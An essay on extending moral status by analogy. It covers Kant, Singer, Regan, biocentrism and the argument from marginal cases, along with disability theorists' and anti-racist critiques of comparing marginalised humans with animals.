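# Extending moral status by analogy, and the place of the human as its reference point

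## What moral standing is and what it means to extend it

A being has moral status, or moral standing, if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Philosophers disagree about which beings have it. Animals are the main case, but the dispute extends to embryos, trees, species and ecosystems, and some philosophers now raise it about machines. Many of the arguments start from humans, because the standing of an ordinary human being is almost the only thing nobody in the discussion denies.

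A stranger who twists a child's arm for fun wrongs the child, quite apart from upsetting the parents. Most people would say that twisting a dog's leg for fun is wrong too, but it is harder to say who is wronged. It may be the dog, only the owner, or nobody in particular, in which case the fault lies in the stranger's character. To say that he has wronged the dog is to credit the dog with moral status. Someone who reaches that conclusion by reasoning from the child's case is practising extensionism, which means taking moral concepts first applied to humans and applying them to other beings that share a relevant feature.

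Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, explains moral standing by contrasting a person with a painting. One might have a duty not to damage either, but only the person matters for their own sake. The book chapter *Moral Status* traces the difference to interests. Nothing can go well or badly for a painting or a car, so no duty can rest on how things go for it. The philosopher David DeGrazia builds this into a definition, which *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) takes up. A being has moral status if moral agents have obligations regarding it, it has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. DeGrazia uses the word "status" in addition to "interests" and "obligations" because it is a convenient shorthand. *Moral Status* adds a reason that matters more for extensionism, which is that talk of status connects what a being is like (that it feels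 pain, say) with what others owe it.

Many people, including Kant, have condemned cruelty to dogs without granting dogs any moral status. In a passage from Kant's lectures that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, a man shoots a dog that is no longer of use to him. Kant held that the man fails in no duty to the dog, because the dog cannot judge, but that he damages his own humanity, and that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. Tom Regan, a leading defender of animal rights, calls positions like this "indirect duty views". In an essay on the Animals Voice website, he gives the example of a neighbour who kicks your dog. People with an indirect duty view agree that the neighbour did wrong, but they think he has duties *regarding* the dog and none *to* it.

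Kant's remark that the dog cannot judge brings together moral agency and moral patienthood, which are worth keeping apart. A moral agent can have duties and be responsible for what it does, while a moral patient is a being to whom others can owe duties. An ordinary adult is both. A baby who pulls your hair has broken no duty, yet adults owe the baby a great deal, so a being can be a patient without being an agent. (Regan uses "patient" only for beings that are not also agents, but the wider use is more common.) The dog's inability to judge shows that it is not an agent. Kant's conclusion that nobody owes it anything also depends on his theory that only rational beings are ends in themselves.

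The words "so that others can wrong it" also involve a theoretical assumption. Utilitarians judge an act by the total welfare it produces, and for them a being's moral status consists in having its welfare counted in that total. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, non-utilitarians have a stronger notion of status, on which there are reasons to act for a being's sake that come before any such total and may conflict with it, and anyone who ignores those reasons wrongs the being. Utilitarians can also speak of wronging a being, but they don't need to. An earlier version of the entry included "such that it can be wronged" in its definition, but the current version leaves it out. The difference is slight in the case of the dog's twisted leg, because on either view the pain counts for the dog's own sake.

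Granting the dog moral status also leaves open how strong that status is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on animals compares having status to showing up on a radar screen, where the signal may be strong or weak. Some philosophers think that status comes in degrees and reserve "full moral status" for the highest, which brings a very strong presumption against killing or experimenting on the being, even for the sake of something else of value. A dog might have some status but not full status. We can't infer a being's status from who would be rescued first. Someone who would pull the child from a fire before the dog may simply think that the child has more to lose by dying, which is compatible with the two having equal status.

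### Two kinds of analogy

People usually say that we extend moral standing from the child to the dog "by analogy". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes theorists "arguing by analogy" who extend rights to animals on the ground that animals have capacities like those of infants or disabled humans. This argument combines a claim about what animals are like with a claim about how to treat them. Sebo similarly treats which features give a being standing as an ethical question and which beings have those features as an empirical one. Analogy can help answer either question, but it works differently in each.

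An inductive analogy supports a factual claim. A person knows that a burn hurts her, and that she has nerves, cries out when burned and afterwards avoids the stove. A dog that has been burned also has nerves, yelps and avoids the stove, so it probably feels pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) treats this pattern as typical: known similarities between two things give some degree of support to the claim that they share a further one. According to Trudy Govier's *Analogies and Missing Premises* (1989), the case one argues from must be real, its features must come from observation, and the conclusion is a kind of prediction. Elsewhere she gives the example of predicting the sweetener cyclamate's effects on people from its effects on rats. Later experience may show that the prediction was wrong.

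A consistency analogy supports a verdict. Govier's own name for it is "a priori analogy", because no observation could confirm or refute its conclusion. For the dog it goes like this:

1. The child feels pain.
2. The dog feels pain.
3. The child's pain counts morally.
4. So the dog's pain counts morally.

Whoever accepts line 4 has decided how to treat the dog, because of the requirement to treat relevantly similar cases similarly. Govier's *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* distinguishes this requirement from the ban on contradicting oneself. A judge who gives one thief three years and another three months has not contradicted himself, but he has been inconsistent and unjust unless there is a relevant difference between the thieves. The case one argues from need not have happened. Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion starts from a person who wakes to find herself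 connected to a dying violinist who needs her body to live. Pointing out that no such violinist exists does not answer the argument.

The argument about the dog uses the two kinds of analogy in sequence. The inductive analogy supplies line 2, and the consistency analogy builds on it. This is presumably why they are so easy to confuse, but either can fail while the other holds.

Suppose the dog is a very good mechanical toy. It has fur, yelps, and backs away from the boot that kicked it, but it feels no pain. Anyone who inferred pain from its behaviour would be wrong about the facts, but their moral reasoning would be fine, because if the toy did feel pain, its pain would count. Insects are a harder case because nobody is sure whether they feel pain. Now suppose the dog is real, and a man says, "Of course it hurts, but it's only a dog." He accepts the inductive analogy completely. More neuroscience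 will not change his mind, because he disputes only the step from line 3 to line 4. To defend his view, he has to name a difference between child and dog that bears on whether pain counts.

Sometimes a moral judgment about one being doesn't apply to another, even though the two are alike in some ways, because they differ in a way that matters to the judgment. Keeping a child out of school wrongs the child. There is good evidence that dogs are also curious and learn quickly, but keeping a dog out of school doesn't wrong it, because its later life doesn't depend on schooling as a child's does.

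To find out which similarities a consistency analogy relies on, Govier advises considering a third case. A dentist can hurt a child without wronging her, so pain alone did not make the stranger's act wrong. It also mattered that the child got no benefit from it, and the original comparison depended on this unstated fact. The same correction applies to the dog, since a vet may hurt a dog for its own good. It also shows why line 3 should read "the child's pain counts" rather than "hurting the child is always wrong".

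Logicians disagree about whether the argument has a missing premise. If the child's pain counts *because* it is pain, the arguer seems to believe that the pain of every being that can feel it counts. If we add that principle as a premise, the conclusion follows strictly. But the principle and line 2 are then enough to prove it, so lines 1 and 3, and with them the comparison to the child, are unnecessary and the argument is no longer an analogy. Derek Allen accepts this result. As Govier reports his view, the principle is a premise of the argument whether or not anybody can know it to be true. John Wisdom, whose 1957 lectures started Govier on the subject, held the opposite view. He thought that we know principles only through cases, so a case cannot rest on a principle.

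Govier takes a middle position. She holds that if the analogy is sound, some general principle must be true, but the arguer often cannot say which and may well pick the wrong one. For example, one can see that the stranger did the same sort of thing to the dog as to the child without knowing whether the likeness lies in pain, fear, or the victim's helplessness. A critic who refutes "all pain counts" may therefore have refuted a principle that the argument never depended on. David Hitchcock suggests a looser principle, that things of this type count *unless* some special circumstance holds. This seems closest to how people argue about animals, since they often disagree about whether being a dog is a special circumstance.

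This disagreement affects how much the human matters to the argument. If Allen is right, the child is an illustration, and any other being in pain would have served. If Wisdom is right, the argument rests on the child, and it is fair to ask what follows from starting there.

### Three roles for the human

The human can enter this reasoning as a starting case, as a standard or as a judge.

The human is a *starting case* when the reasoning begins with humans because their moral standing is already agreed on. The example above began with the child only because nobody doubts that the child has moral standing. Someone who had grown up among dogs and never met a child could make the same argument from dogs to children.

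The human is a *standard* when a being counts only if, or only as far as, it resembles humans. We can distinguish a standard from a starting case by imagining a creature that feels pain but is otherwise as unlike us as possible, with no face, voice or social life. Someone who started with the child and decided that pain is the relevant feature must grant the creature moral standing, while someone who uses the human as the standard will give it less standing, or none, because it resembles us so little.

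The human is a *judge* when humans decide who has standing and no one examines their position as deciders. The dog has no say in the decision. More importantly, nothing in lines 1 to 4 shows whether the person making the argument is fit to make it or stands to gain from the answer.

Humans cannot avoid part of the judge's role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* concedes that all ethics is human-centred in one sense, since as far as anyone knows only humans reflect on ethical matters. The entry separates this from what environmental philosophers usually mean by "anthropocentrism", which is granting moral standing to humans alone. A human judge can still grant moral standing to a dog or a river, so the complaint has to be that the judge goes unexamined, not just that the judge is human.

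*Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, by the political theorist Mylius, contains the closest published parallel to these roles. A way of thinking is *perceptually* anthropocentric if it draws on what human senses deliver, which all human thinking does. It is *descriptively* anthropocentric if it begins from the human or takes the human as its reference point, and *normatively* anthropocentric if it privileges humans, whether by claiming that they are superior or just by steering inquiry towards them. Mylius compares the descriptive kind to putting the sun at the centre of the solar system, since astronomers measure from the sun without thinking it the most valuable body in it. A defender of extensionism could likewise say that beginning with the child doesn't mean thinking the child the most valuable being.

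The fit is loose, though, because Mylius puts "begins from" and "takes as its reference point" under one heading, and an argument about standing can do one without the other, as the faceless creature shows. Mylius also warns that even a mere starting point constrains what follows. A historian who understands the rest of the world by reference to Europe will struggle to write a history of India on its own terms, even without claiming that Europe is better, because the available concepts (civilisation, freedom, progress) already have European experience in them. In the same way, someone might begin with the child, look for what makes the child matter, and come back with a list of features on which children happen to score well. A starting case could then turn into a standard without anybody deciding that it should. Much of the dispute over extensionism is about whether this has to happen. Defenders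 tend to describe their arguments as starting from humans, while critics take them to make humans the measure or the court.

### The widening circle

People usually picture the extension of moral standing as a growing circle. The oldest known version, from the second-century Stoic Hierocles, includes only humans. He described each person as standing at the centre of a series of rings, with family close in, the whole human race in the widest ring, and duty strongest towards the innermost. He ordered the rings by closeness to the person at the centre and did not argue from likeness.

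MacClellan (2024), in *Ethical Extensionism Defended*, traces extensionism, which argues from likeness, to eighteenth-century calls to widen the moral community and the vote. An early example is Thomas Taylor's satire *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, written in 1792 in answer to Mary Wollstonecraft's defence of the rights of women. Taylor argued that if her reasoning was sound for women, it was also sound for dogs, cats and horses. Since rights for brutes were absurd, he concluded that her reasoning failed for women too. His argument is formally valid, and like cases should be treated alike, but consistency alone cannot settle whether to grant rights to animals or deny them to women. The pamphlet reads differently now because readers no longer share Taylor's certainty about which conclusion is absurd. Yücel (2024), in *The place of animals in Wollstonecraft's early educational writings*,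 asks whether the satire unwittingly put forward a defence of animal rights already present in Wollstonecraft's arguments.

Jeremy Bentham had made the same comparison in earnest a few years before. In a passage printed in 1780 and published in 1789, he recalled that the law had treated slaves much as it still treated animals. He wrote that the French had already seen that black skin is no reason to abandon a person to a tormentor, and he hoped people would one day see that the number of a creature's legs is no better a reason. He considered drawing the line at reason or speech, but set both aside for the question "Can they suffer?" Bentham started from the wrongful exclusion of some humans by others, which his readers could recognise as a mistake.

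W. E. H. Lecky's *History of European Morals* (1869) describes moral history as a widening circle of concern that takes in first the family, then class and nation, then humanity, and finally the treatment of animals. By 1906 J. Howard Moore was citing Darwin in support, arguing that because evolution had shown the unity of life, consistency required gentleness towards all of it. Peter Singer gave the idea its modern name in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), which argues that reasoning extends concern from kin to strangers and then to animals, and that the only justifiable stopping point is to include every being whose welfare our actions can affect.

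The image of a steadily expanding moral circle oversimplifies the history. Many societies no longer give gods and ancestors the place they once had, and some animals have lost the protection of being sacred. Traditions that teach *ahimsa*, or non-harm, gave animals a higher place than Western traditions did, and they didn't get there by gradually widening the circle. In 1994 Robert Wright offered an explanation he meant as the most cynical one available, that sages who urge a wider circle also widen their own influence. This is also an early form of the objection that the people who judge who belongs in the circle may have a stake in the answer.

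The word "extensionism" is much newer than the practice, and its tone varies by writer. Carter (2005), in *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism*, uses it neutrally for a process that had been under way in moral theory for about thirty years. *Two Examples of Moral Extensionism*, a chapter in an environmental ethics textbook, uses it for the view that rights, standing and considerability, though devised for humans, may also apply to some beings outside the usual moral community. Its two examples are Singer and Regan. Environmental philosophers often use the word to distinguish those who find value in individual creatures from those who find it in wholes such as species and ecosystems. Some of the second group use it impatiently, because they wanted a new ethics and think extensionism only applies the old one to more beings.

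MacClellan, who defends extensionism, describes it as taking a valuable trait already recognised "in us" and arguing for recognising that value in other beings. McKenna (2023), in *The Question of Veganism, the Dangers of Moral Extensionism*, argues that the whole framework relies on human exceptionalism and human-centredness. The two positions do not directly contradict each other, because MacClellan's definition needs the human only as a starting case, while McKenna's charge is strongest if the human is also the standard or the judge. To sustain the charge against MacClellan, she would have to show that an argument that begins "in us" inevitably gives the human one of those further roles.

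## The case for extension: like beings should be treated alike

The argument that divides MacClellan and McKenna takes four lines to write down. Let F stand for whatever feature makes humans matter morally:

1. Humans matter because they have F, and for no other reason.
2. We should treat like cases alike, so if F is what makes one being matter, every being with F matters.
3. This being has F.
4. So this being matters too.

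MacClellan (2012), in *Minding Nature*, calls this shared-feature argument the Extrapolation Argument. His version, which he takes from the philosopher John Nolt, starts from the premises that agents ought to value us solely because we possess some good and that like cases should be treated alike. It concludes that agents ought to value whatever possesses that good.

The argument is deductively valid, which means that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Nolt showed this in predicate logic. In a slightly simplified notation, F(x) means that x has the feature, and O(x) means that moral agents owe x consideration because of it. For a human h and a dog d, the premises are:

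- F(h) and O(h)
- For all x and y, if F(x) and F(y), then O(x) if and only if O(y)
- F(d)

We can substitute the human (h) for x and the dog (d) for y. Both have F, so agents owe the dog consideration if and only if they owe it to the human. They do owe it to the human, so they also owe it to the dog (O(d)). The logic is the same whatever F is.

The argument depends on the words "for no other reason". Suppose we matter because we feel pain *and* are human. Then the dog meets only one of the two conditions, and premise 1 is false when F is pain. The man who says "it's only a dog" can accept the logic and still reject the conclusion, because he denies that pain is the whole reason.

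Premise 2 is harder to reject. MacClellan supports it with a passage from Thomas Nagel, addressed to someone who is hurting another person. If you would resent the same treatment, you think that whoever did it to you would have a reason to stop. That reason can't be that you are you, because there is nothing so special about you. It must be a reason for anyone not to hurt anyone. This argument covers other people, but it extends to a dog, which may be incapable of resentment, only if the reason lies in the hurt itself, and that is already a claim about F.

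The argument can show that a being has moral standing, but showing that a being lacks it takes a further argument. If the child matters because she feels pain, oaks might still matter for some other reason. MacClellan defends an ethics centred on sentience, but he claims to have shown only that sentience is sufficient for standing, not that it is necessary.

Cantens, in *Racism, Speciesism, and the Argument from Analogy*, points out that reasoning by analogy is not valid, because the premises can be true and the conclusion false. He is right about a bare comparison, since two things can be alike in many ways and still differ in the relevant one. But he proposes establishing what makes the original case wrong and then showing that the other case has it too, which means naming F. After that, as Allen accepts, the argument no longer needs the analogy.

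The analogy is used earlier, to establish whether the dog has F. For sentience, MacClellan relies on likeness to humans in behaviour, in the anatomy of the nervous system and in the evolutionary function of pain. The reasoning used to choose F also starts from humans.

MacClellan asks you to imagine losing your properties one at a time and to consider, after each loss, whether other people could stop taking you into account. Losing your education would make no difference. He thinks losing the ability to reason wouldn't either, since hardly anyone would agree in advance that others may torture them once it is gone. But if you became permanently unconscious, he thinks there would be nobody left to wrong directly, though people would still have duties to your family and perhaps to the person you used to be. He concludes that others must take you into account because you are sentient, by which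 he means capable of experiences that feel good or bad.

He also cites the law, which now recognises brain death as well as the stopping of the heart and lungs, but this is weaker evidence than he suggests. The American model statute of 1981 requires the loss of all brain function, including the brain stem's, so a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who breathes unaided but seems to experience nothing, is legally alive. The thought experiment therefore has to succeed without legal support, and critics have called it circular to find F by examining humans and then measure everything else by it.

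### Four candidates for F

An ordinary adult can reason, has a life that goes well or badly from the inside, feels pain and is alive. We can't tell which of these features is F by starting from such a person, because she has all of them. Kant defended rational agency, Regan defended being the subject of a life, and Singer defended sentience. Goodpaster (1978), in *On Being Morally Considerable*, and Paul Taylor, in *Respect for Nature* (1986), defended being alive. The table shows which beings get standing from each feature.

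| F | Newborn baby | Dog | Honeybee | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agency | No | No | No | No |
| Being the subject of a life | Uncertain | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Sentience | Yes | Yes | If it can feel | No |
| Being alive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that animals and humans both have desires that push them to act, but that only humans can stand back from a desire and choose whether to follow it. He wrote about rational beings in general, so a rational Martian would have moral standing and a dog would not. Newborns are an awkward case because they cannot stand back from their desires either. MacClellan says philosophers have recognised this problem since Schopenhauer, and those sympathetic to Kant have been trying to solve it ever since. One of them, Christine Korsgaard, reaches a view close to Singer's about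 who counts. She holds that pitying a suffering animal means perceiving a reason to help it, and that we cannot hear its cries as mere noise, just as we cannot hear a person's words that way.

Regan's "subject of a life" is a being with beliefs, desires, memories and expectations, whose life can go better or worse for it regardless of its usefulness to others. He was confident that normal mammals aged a year or more qualify, and he wanted to give younger humans the benefit of the doubt. He argued that all subjects of a life have equal inherent value, and that nobody may treat them merely as a means, however large the total benefit. His conclusion is therefore stronger than Singer's but covers fewer beings. For example, Regan would have to reject a painful experiment on one dog that spared a thousand others, which a utilitarian could in principle approve.

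Goodpaster thought it arbitrary to limit moral consideration to sentient beings. Pain helps organisms avoid threats to their lives, so he thought the capacity to suffer serves something more basic, life, which a tree also has. He separated the question of whether a being deserves consideration from the question of how much, so he did not conclude that a tree counts as much as a person. Taylor went further and held that all organisms have equal inherent worth. He described each one as a "teleological centre of life", whose activities all tend towards its own survival and growth.

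MacClellan answers that a thing's origin doesn't settle what is valuable about it. Evolution may have given us love because it keeps parents near their children, but we don't value love only for that. He also points out that oil is good for a car much as water is good for a tree, yet almost nobody thinks that cars have moral standing. A biocentrist (someone who gives standing to every living thing) can reply that the car's purposes come from its makers while the tree's are its own. MacClellan doubts that a purpose's origin could matter so much. His other question, why a tree's good should give anybody a reason to act, seems to me more troublesome for biocentrists. We know that pain is bad by feeling it, and nothing comparable tells us that a tree's withering is bad *for the tree* in a sense that calls for our help.

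Nicholas Agar's biocentrism shows how a human standard can return unnoticed. According to MacClellan, Agar credits even a virus that infects bacteria with intrinsic value. Yet he requires future computers to have something like the ability to pass as an intelligent human in conversation. If a virus represents the world well enough to have intrinsic value, it is hard to see why a machine should have to do so much better.

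Sentience has the most support of the four among writers on animals. Mogensen reports in *Once More Without Feeling* that many philosophers think a being must be conscious to have moral standing, but that the number who doubt this appears to be growing.

### Equal consideration of interests

Singer's argument for sentience as the basis of moral status begins with equality among humans. In *All Animals Are Equal*, first published in 1974, Singer (1986) observes that people differ in intelligence, kindness and even their capacity for pain, so human equality cannot depend on their being alike in these ways. He takes equality to be a rule about how to treat people, which requires giving the same weight to the like interests of everyone an action affects. A clever person's headache counts no more than an equally bad headache in someone less clever, and if cleverness makes no difference there,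 a dog's lack of it can hardly make its pain count for less.

Singer calls this the principle of equal consideration of interests. It applies only to beings that have interests, and he argues that only sentient beings do. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing contrary to its interests, because it cannot suffer, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented because it will suffer if it is. Singer needs this further argument to exclude the oak, and Goodpaster disagrees with it because he thinks a tree has an interest in water and light even though it feels nothing.

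Singer uses Richard Ryder's word "speciesism" for the wrong of giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. In Singer's view, speciesists give extra weight to the interests of their own species just as racists do to those of their own race, and "the pattern is the same in each case".

Equal consideration does not mean equal treatment, as Singer argues in reply to Thomas Taylor's satire on the rights of brutes. One could answer Taylor by saying that women can vote as intelligently as men and dogs cannot vote at all, so women deserve equal rights and dogs do not. Singer thinks this answer is correct as far as it goes but misses what equality is. Many feminists claim a right to abortion for women but not for men, because men cannot have abortions. Talking of a pig's right to vote is pointless for the same reason. Another example, from the passages collected in *Singer,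 "All Animals Are Equal...," from Animal Liberation Now (2023)* (2025), is that concern for children requires us to teach them to read, while concern for pigs may require little more than leaving them in a suitable place with other pigs.

The principle can also lead to different treatment where the injury looks the same. Suppose a child and a dog each need a painful injection. The child may dread it for days, which the dog won't. But a parent can tell the child that it will soon be over, and nobody can explain this to the dog. Equal consideration requires us to count both differences, and it does not guarantee priority to either the child or the dog.

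In practice, human interests will often take priority because humans often have more at stake. A child who never learns arithmetic loses opportunities that no rat could have had. Singer asks for equal weight only "in so far as rough comparisons can be made", and some comparisons are very rough. Only humans can make them, and it is not obvious how they should weigh the years of smells and chases a dog loses by dying young against a human's plans.

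### The argument from marginal cases

Infants, and people with severe brain damage or advanced dementia, have some of the four candidate features without the others. Philosophers call them "marginal cases" and call the argument that appeals to them the argument from marginal cases. Oscar Horta prefers "species overlap", because the word "marginal" encourages people to think only about capacities and forget relationships, as Bauer and Svolba note in *Justice at the Margins*. MacClellan traces the argument back at least to Porphyry, a third-century vegetarian philosopher.

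One version demands only consistency. MacClellan gives it in a form that follows Singer:

1. If all humans, and only humans, have full and equal moral status, there must be some property that all and only humans have and that can justify it.
2. Some humans lack any plausible property that only humans have, such as rationality.
3. Most animals share any plausible property that all humans have, such as sentience.
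4. So nobody can defend the claim that all and only humans have full and equal moral status.

Any capacity used to justify a special status for humans will either leave out some humans or include some animals. Rationality, for example, leaves out newborns. If the requirement is relaxed until newborns qualify, say to being able to feel pain, then pigs qualify as well.

He now knows that his beliefs are inconsistent, but not which of them to give up. Koshak and Reynolds (2024), in *Ability*, describe three options. He could treat animals as well as he treats humans, treat the humans in question as badly as he treats animals, or compromise by treating the animals somewhat better and those humans somewhat worse.

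Singer asks people who experiment on animals whether they would perform an experiment on an orphaned human infant if many lives depended on it. He makes the infant an orphan to keep the parents' feelings out of the question. If they would not, he thinks their willingness to use an adult ape or cat is simple discrimination, because the animal is more aware than the infant of what is happening to it and, as far as anyone can tell, at least as sensitive to pain. But an experimenter who was willing to use the infant would be consistent, so we would need some other argument to show that he was wrong.

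The other version supplies one by asserting animals' standing outright. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy it runs:

1. If we are justified in denying direct moral status to animals, we are justified in denying it to the marginal cases.
2. We are not justified in denying it to the marginal cases.
3. So we are not justified in denying it to animals.

This argument is valid too, and premise 2 rules out the experimenter's answer by holding the standing of every human fixed, so that only our view of animals can change. But the argument can't persuade someone who rejects premise 2. MacClellan considers this its main weakness, because a critic could insist that only moral agents matter, even if that excludes infants. He thinks the shared-feature argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on the critic's view of infants. The critic only has to agree that he himself matters and say why.

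Philosophers also disagree about who the marginal cases are. Infants will usually grow up to be rational, which may give them a claim that a pig lacks. Singer replies that a fetus has the same potential, as do an egg and a sperm considered together, so anyone who relies on potential must oppose abortion and perhaps contraception. Some people will not see this as a problem, and an egg and a sperm are not obviously one thing with a potential. Regan came to see potential as a complication, and R. G. Frey, an early opponent of the argument, excluded people with dementia because we can still infer what they would want from their past choices. According to Koshak and Reynolds, the class of marginal cases shrank in this way until it contained only people with profound intellectual and developmental disabilities.

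Both versions of the argument also assume moral individualism, the view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics and not on its group. Delon (2015) describes this as restricting the relevant characteristics to intrinsic properties, which a being has independently of its context, species or relations. People who think that being human matters in itself, or that moral standing comes from relationships, reject this assumption and therefore premise 1 of the outright version. In their view, a disabled human and a dog might have the same capacities and still have different claims on us.

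Bauer and Svolba reject it with a social contract argument. They imagine people choosing the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. These people would protect everyone in whom they could recognise themselves. An Egyptian pharaoh can think that he might have been born a slave, and a philosopher can think that she might have been born with a severe disability, but neither can think in the same way about having been born a cat. All humans would therefore have full moral status, and animals less. This draws the line where most people want it, but it makes moral status depend on whether we can see ourselves in a being, so the faceless creature that feels pain would fail the test however badly it was suffering.

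The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* attributes a blunter reply to Curtis and Vehmas. They claim that we are more certain that all humans are equal, and superior to animals, than that the arguments against this are valid. G. E. Moore similarly thought he could be more certain that he had hands than that any sceptical argument was sound. Jeff McMahan answers that even firm convictions are open to scrutiny, especially when they conflict with other convictions, and Singer gives such convictions no presumptive weight. Moore's strategy also seems to support human equality better than human superiority. Most of us are extremely confident that disabled people are our equals. Many people are also confident that animals are inferior, but they have a good deal to gain from believing this, which is a reason to trust their confidence less.

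### What critics of extensionism object to

In his 2024 article, MacClellan defends the whole pattern of argument as valid and sound, and he answers four groups of critics. Environmental ethicists complain that extensionism has too austere a view of what is valuable. Feminist ethicists say that it cannot account for the moral significance of difference. Disability theorists find its comparisons offensive, and some animal rights theorists regret that it has failed in practice. He thinks we can learn something from each group, but that none refutes the argument.

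The environmentalists' complaint is the easiest to accommodate. Sentience can be sufficient for standing even if forests and species have value of some other kind, and in his dissertation MacClellan is willing to recognise values besides pleasure and the absence of pain, such as the freedom of wild animals. The feminist complaint is harder to accommodate because it challenges premise 2 and the idea of a "like case". Equal consideration can take account of the differences between a child and a pig once both have standing, but each still has to gain standing by being like the other in some respect.

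The argument has not persuaded most people to stop eating meat. Cantens reports that Americans ate 178 pounds of meat per person in 1975, when Singer published *Animal Liberation*, and 217 pounds in 2018. The number of land animals killed for food in the United States rose from 3.34 billion in 1975 to 9.6 billion in 2021, partly because people switched to chicken, which takes many more animals to produce the same amount of meat. In Gallup polls, the share of vegetarians fell from 6% in 1999 to 4% in 2023. These figures don't show how much meat people would have eaten without the argument, and they have no bearing on whether its premises are true.

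### Comparisons that degrade

The disability theorists' objection led to a confrontation at a 2008 conference at Stony Brook University. Singer asked the philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has a severe cognitive disability, to name morally significant psychological capacities in which people with such disabilities are superior to pigs or dogs. Kittay shook her head. Singer told her that this was a factual question and that she had to "put up or stop saying that". Kittay answered that she had to get over a feeling of nausea before she could respond.

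Koshak and Reynolds report that Alice Crary traces the clash to different ideas about moral reasoning. Singer thinks that personal attachments distort our view of what others are like, so he could see Kittay's nausea only as an obstacle. Kittay thinks that people who know Sesha see something about her that is really there. When Singer mentioned taking students to a neonatal unit, Kittay suggested that he also take them to a community of group homes for people with severe disabilities. Singer asked what the visit would add to his argument.

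Kittay also has a more practical worry, taken from Robert Nozick, that people who accept the comparison might treat some humans much worse instead of treating animals better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on cognitive disability describes the dispute over these humans' status as a kind of "philosophical blowback" from the debates about animals and abortion.

In his dissertation, MacClellan replies that nobody intends the argument to denigrate disabled people, and he finds it ironic that defenders of one historically excluded group object to arguments for including another. He also cites Lori Gruen, who observes that a good argument may still be offensive, and that people who stress their relationships with disabled relatives tend to underestimate the relationships we can have with animals. McMahan likewise says that the argument's proponents were not motivated by a wish to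 question the status of cognitively disabled people.

I doubt that intentions settle much here, because Kittay worries about what people may conclude from the argument. What they may conclude depends on the version. Anyone who accepts the outright version has to accept premise 2, which affirms the standing of disabled people, so they cannot use the argument to lower that standing. The consistency version does permit lowering it, as Kittay fears. Koshak and Reynolds find that few proponents have kept the standing of disabled people where it was. Singer has proposed replacing the equality of all humans with "a more graduated view" in which status depends partly on cognitive ability.

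This is surprising from someone who thinks that a clever person's headache counts for no more than anyone else's, but Singer treats killing differently from pain. In a note to his 1974 essay, he considers the view that killing a human is wrong partly because most humans are aware of existing over time and have plans for the future. Anyone who holds this view, he says, must also hold that killing an infant is less serious than killing certain adult mammals. So a person can accept equal consideration of suffering without accepting what Singer says about death, which accounts for much of what alarms disability theorists.

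Sunaura Taylor, a disabled writer who campaigns for animals, objects in *Beasts of Burden* (2017) that the argument from marginal cases keeps typical human intelligence as the measure and ranks both disabled people and animals by how far they fall short of it. She does not find comparison with animals insulting. In her view, a single prejudice in favour of able minds and bodies harms both groups. Defenders can reply that they use this measure only to refute people who rely on it. That is a fair defence of Bentham, who set reason aside and asked about suffering, but it is less convincing for writers who make the argument and then grade the value of lives by cognitive ability.

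The comparison with racial oppression raises a separate problem. In 2003 the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) began touring an exhibit called *The Holocaust on Your Plate*, which paired photographs of concentration camp prisoners with photographs of farm animals. PETA withdrew it in 2005 after widespread condemnation. A replacement exhibit, which compared animals to slaves, appeared around the country until 2011. Scot X. Esdaile, a former president of a local branch of the civil rights organisation NAACP, said of PETA's treatment of Black people that it had "used us enough".

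The usual defence is that the comparison offends only those who already think animals inferior. Cantens accepts that many of those offended probably do hold speciesist beliefs, but he thinks the defence misses the point. European colonisers justified slavery and genocide by classing other peoples as less than human. "Animal", when applied to people, came to mean worthless, and someone whose community has lived with that meaning cannot be expected to hear it as a neutral biological term. Cantens also cites Samantha Pergadia's observation that a viewer of the paired images may raise the hens to the level of the prisoners or lower the prisoners to the level of the hens. Nothing in the pictures prevents the second reading. Consistency arguments can also be taken in either direction, and Thomas Taylor's satire exploited this.

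Cantens also argues that dehumanisation is a wrong of its own. It includes teaching people to despise themselves, which James Baldwin described from his childhood in Harlem. The writer Syl Ko points out that an animal cannot suffer from feeling less than human. Cantens agrees that both cases are "arbitrary discrimination", but says this description leaves out most of what was done to the human victims. He would prefer activists to examine how the two kinds of oppression are historically connected. In ancient Sumer, for instance, people used the same word for castrated slave boys as for young castrated donkeys and oxen.

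This is a good objection to Singer's claim that the pattern is the same in each case, and an even better one to PETA's posters. It is weaker against the shared-feature argument, which concludes only that the hen matters too. If both the prisoner and the hen can suffer, the suffering of both counts. That doesn't mean they suffered the same wrong, just as two people can both have rights without every violation of rights being equally bad. Cantens himself says that the reasoning against arbitrary discrimination is correct as far as it goes.

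### What counts as an ability

Koshak and Reynolds think the argument from marginal cases has a problem even if nobody finds it offensive. It relies throughout on claims about what certain humans can and cannot do, but its proponents rarely define ability or give evidence that these people lack the abilities in question. They pick a capacity, such as self-awareness or planning, and assume that people with profound disabilities don't have it. Koshak and Reynolds call this the "ableist conflation" of profound disability with inability.

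Koshak and Reynolds's main example is a thought experiment from Singer's *Rethinking Life and Death* (1994). Singer describes an institution whose inmates cannot speak and are intellectually well below the normal human level. They have close relationships, follow a simple ethical code and seem to plan ahead. He expects readers to assume they are disabled humans, then reveals that they are chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo. Koshak and Reynolds argue that the trick works because readers already picture disabled people as incapable. Singer never has to show that any actual person is less capable than the chimpanzees.

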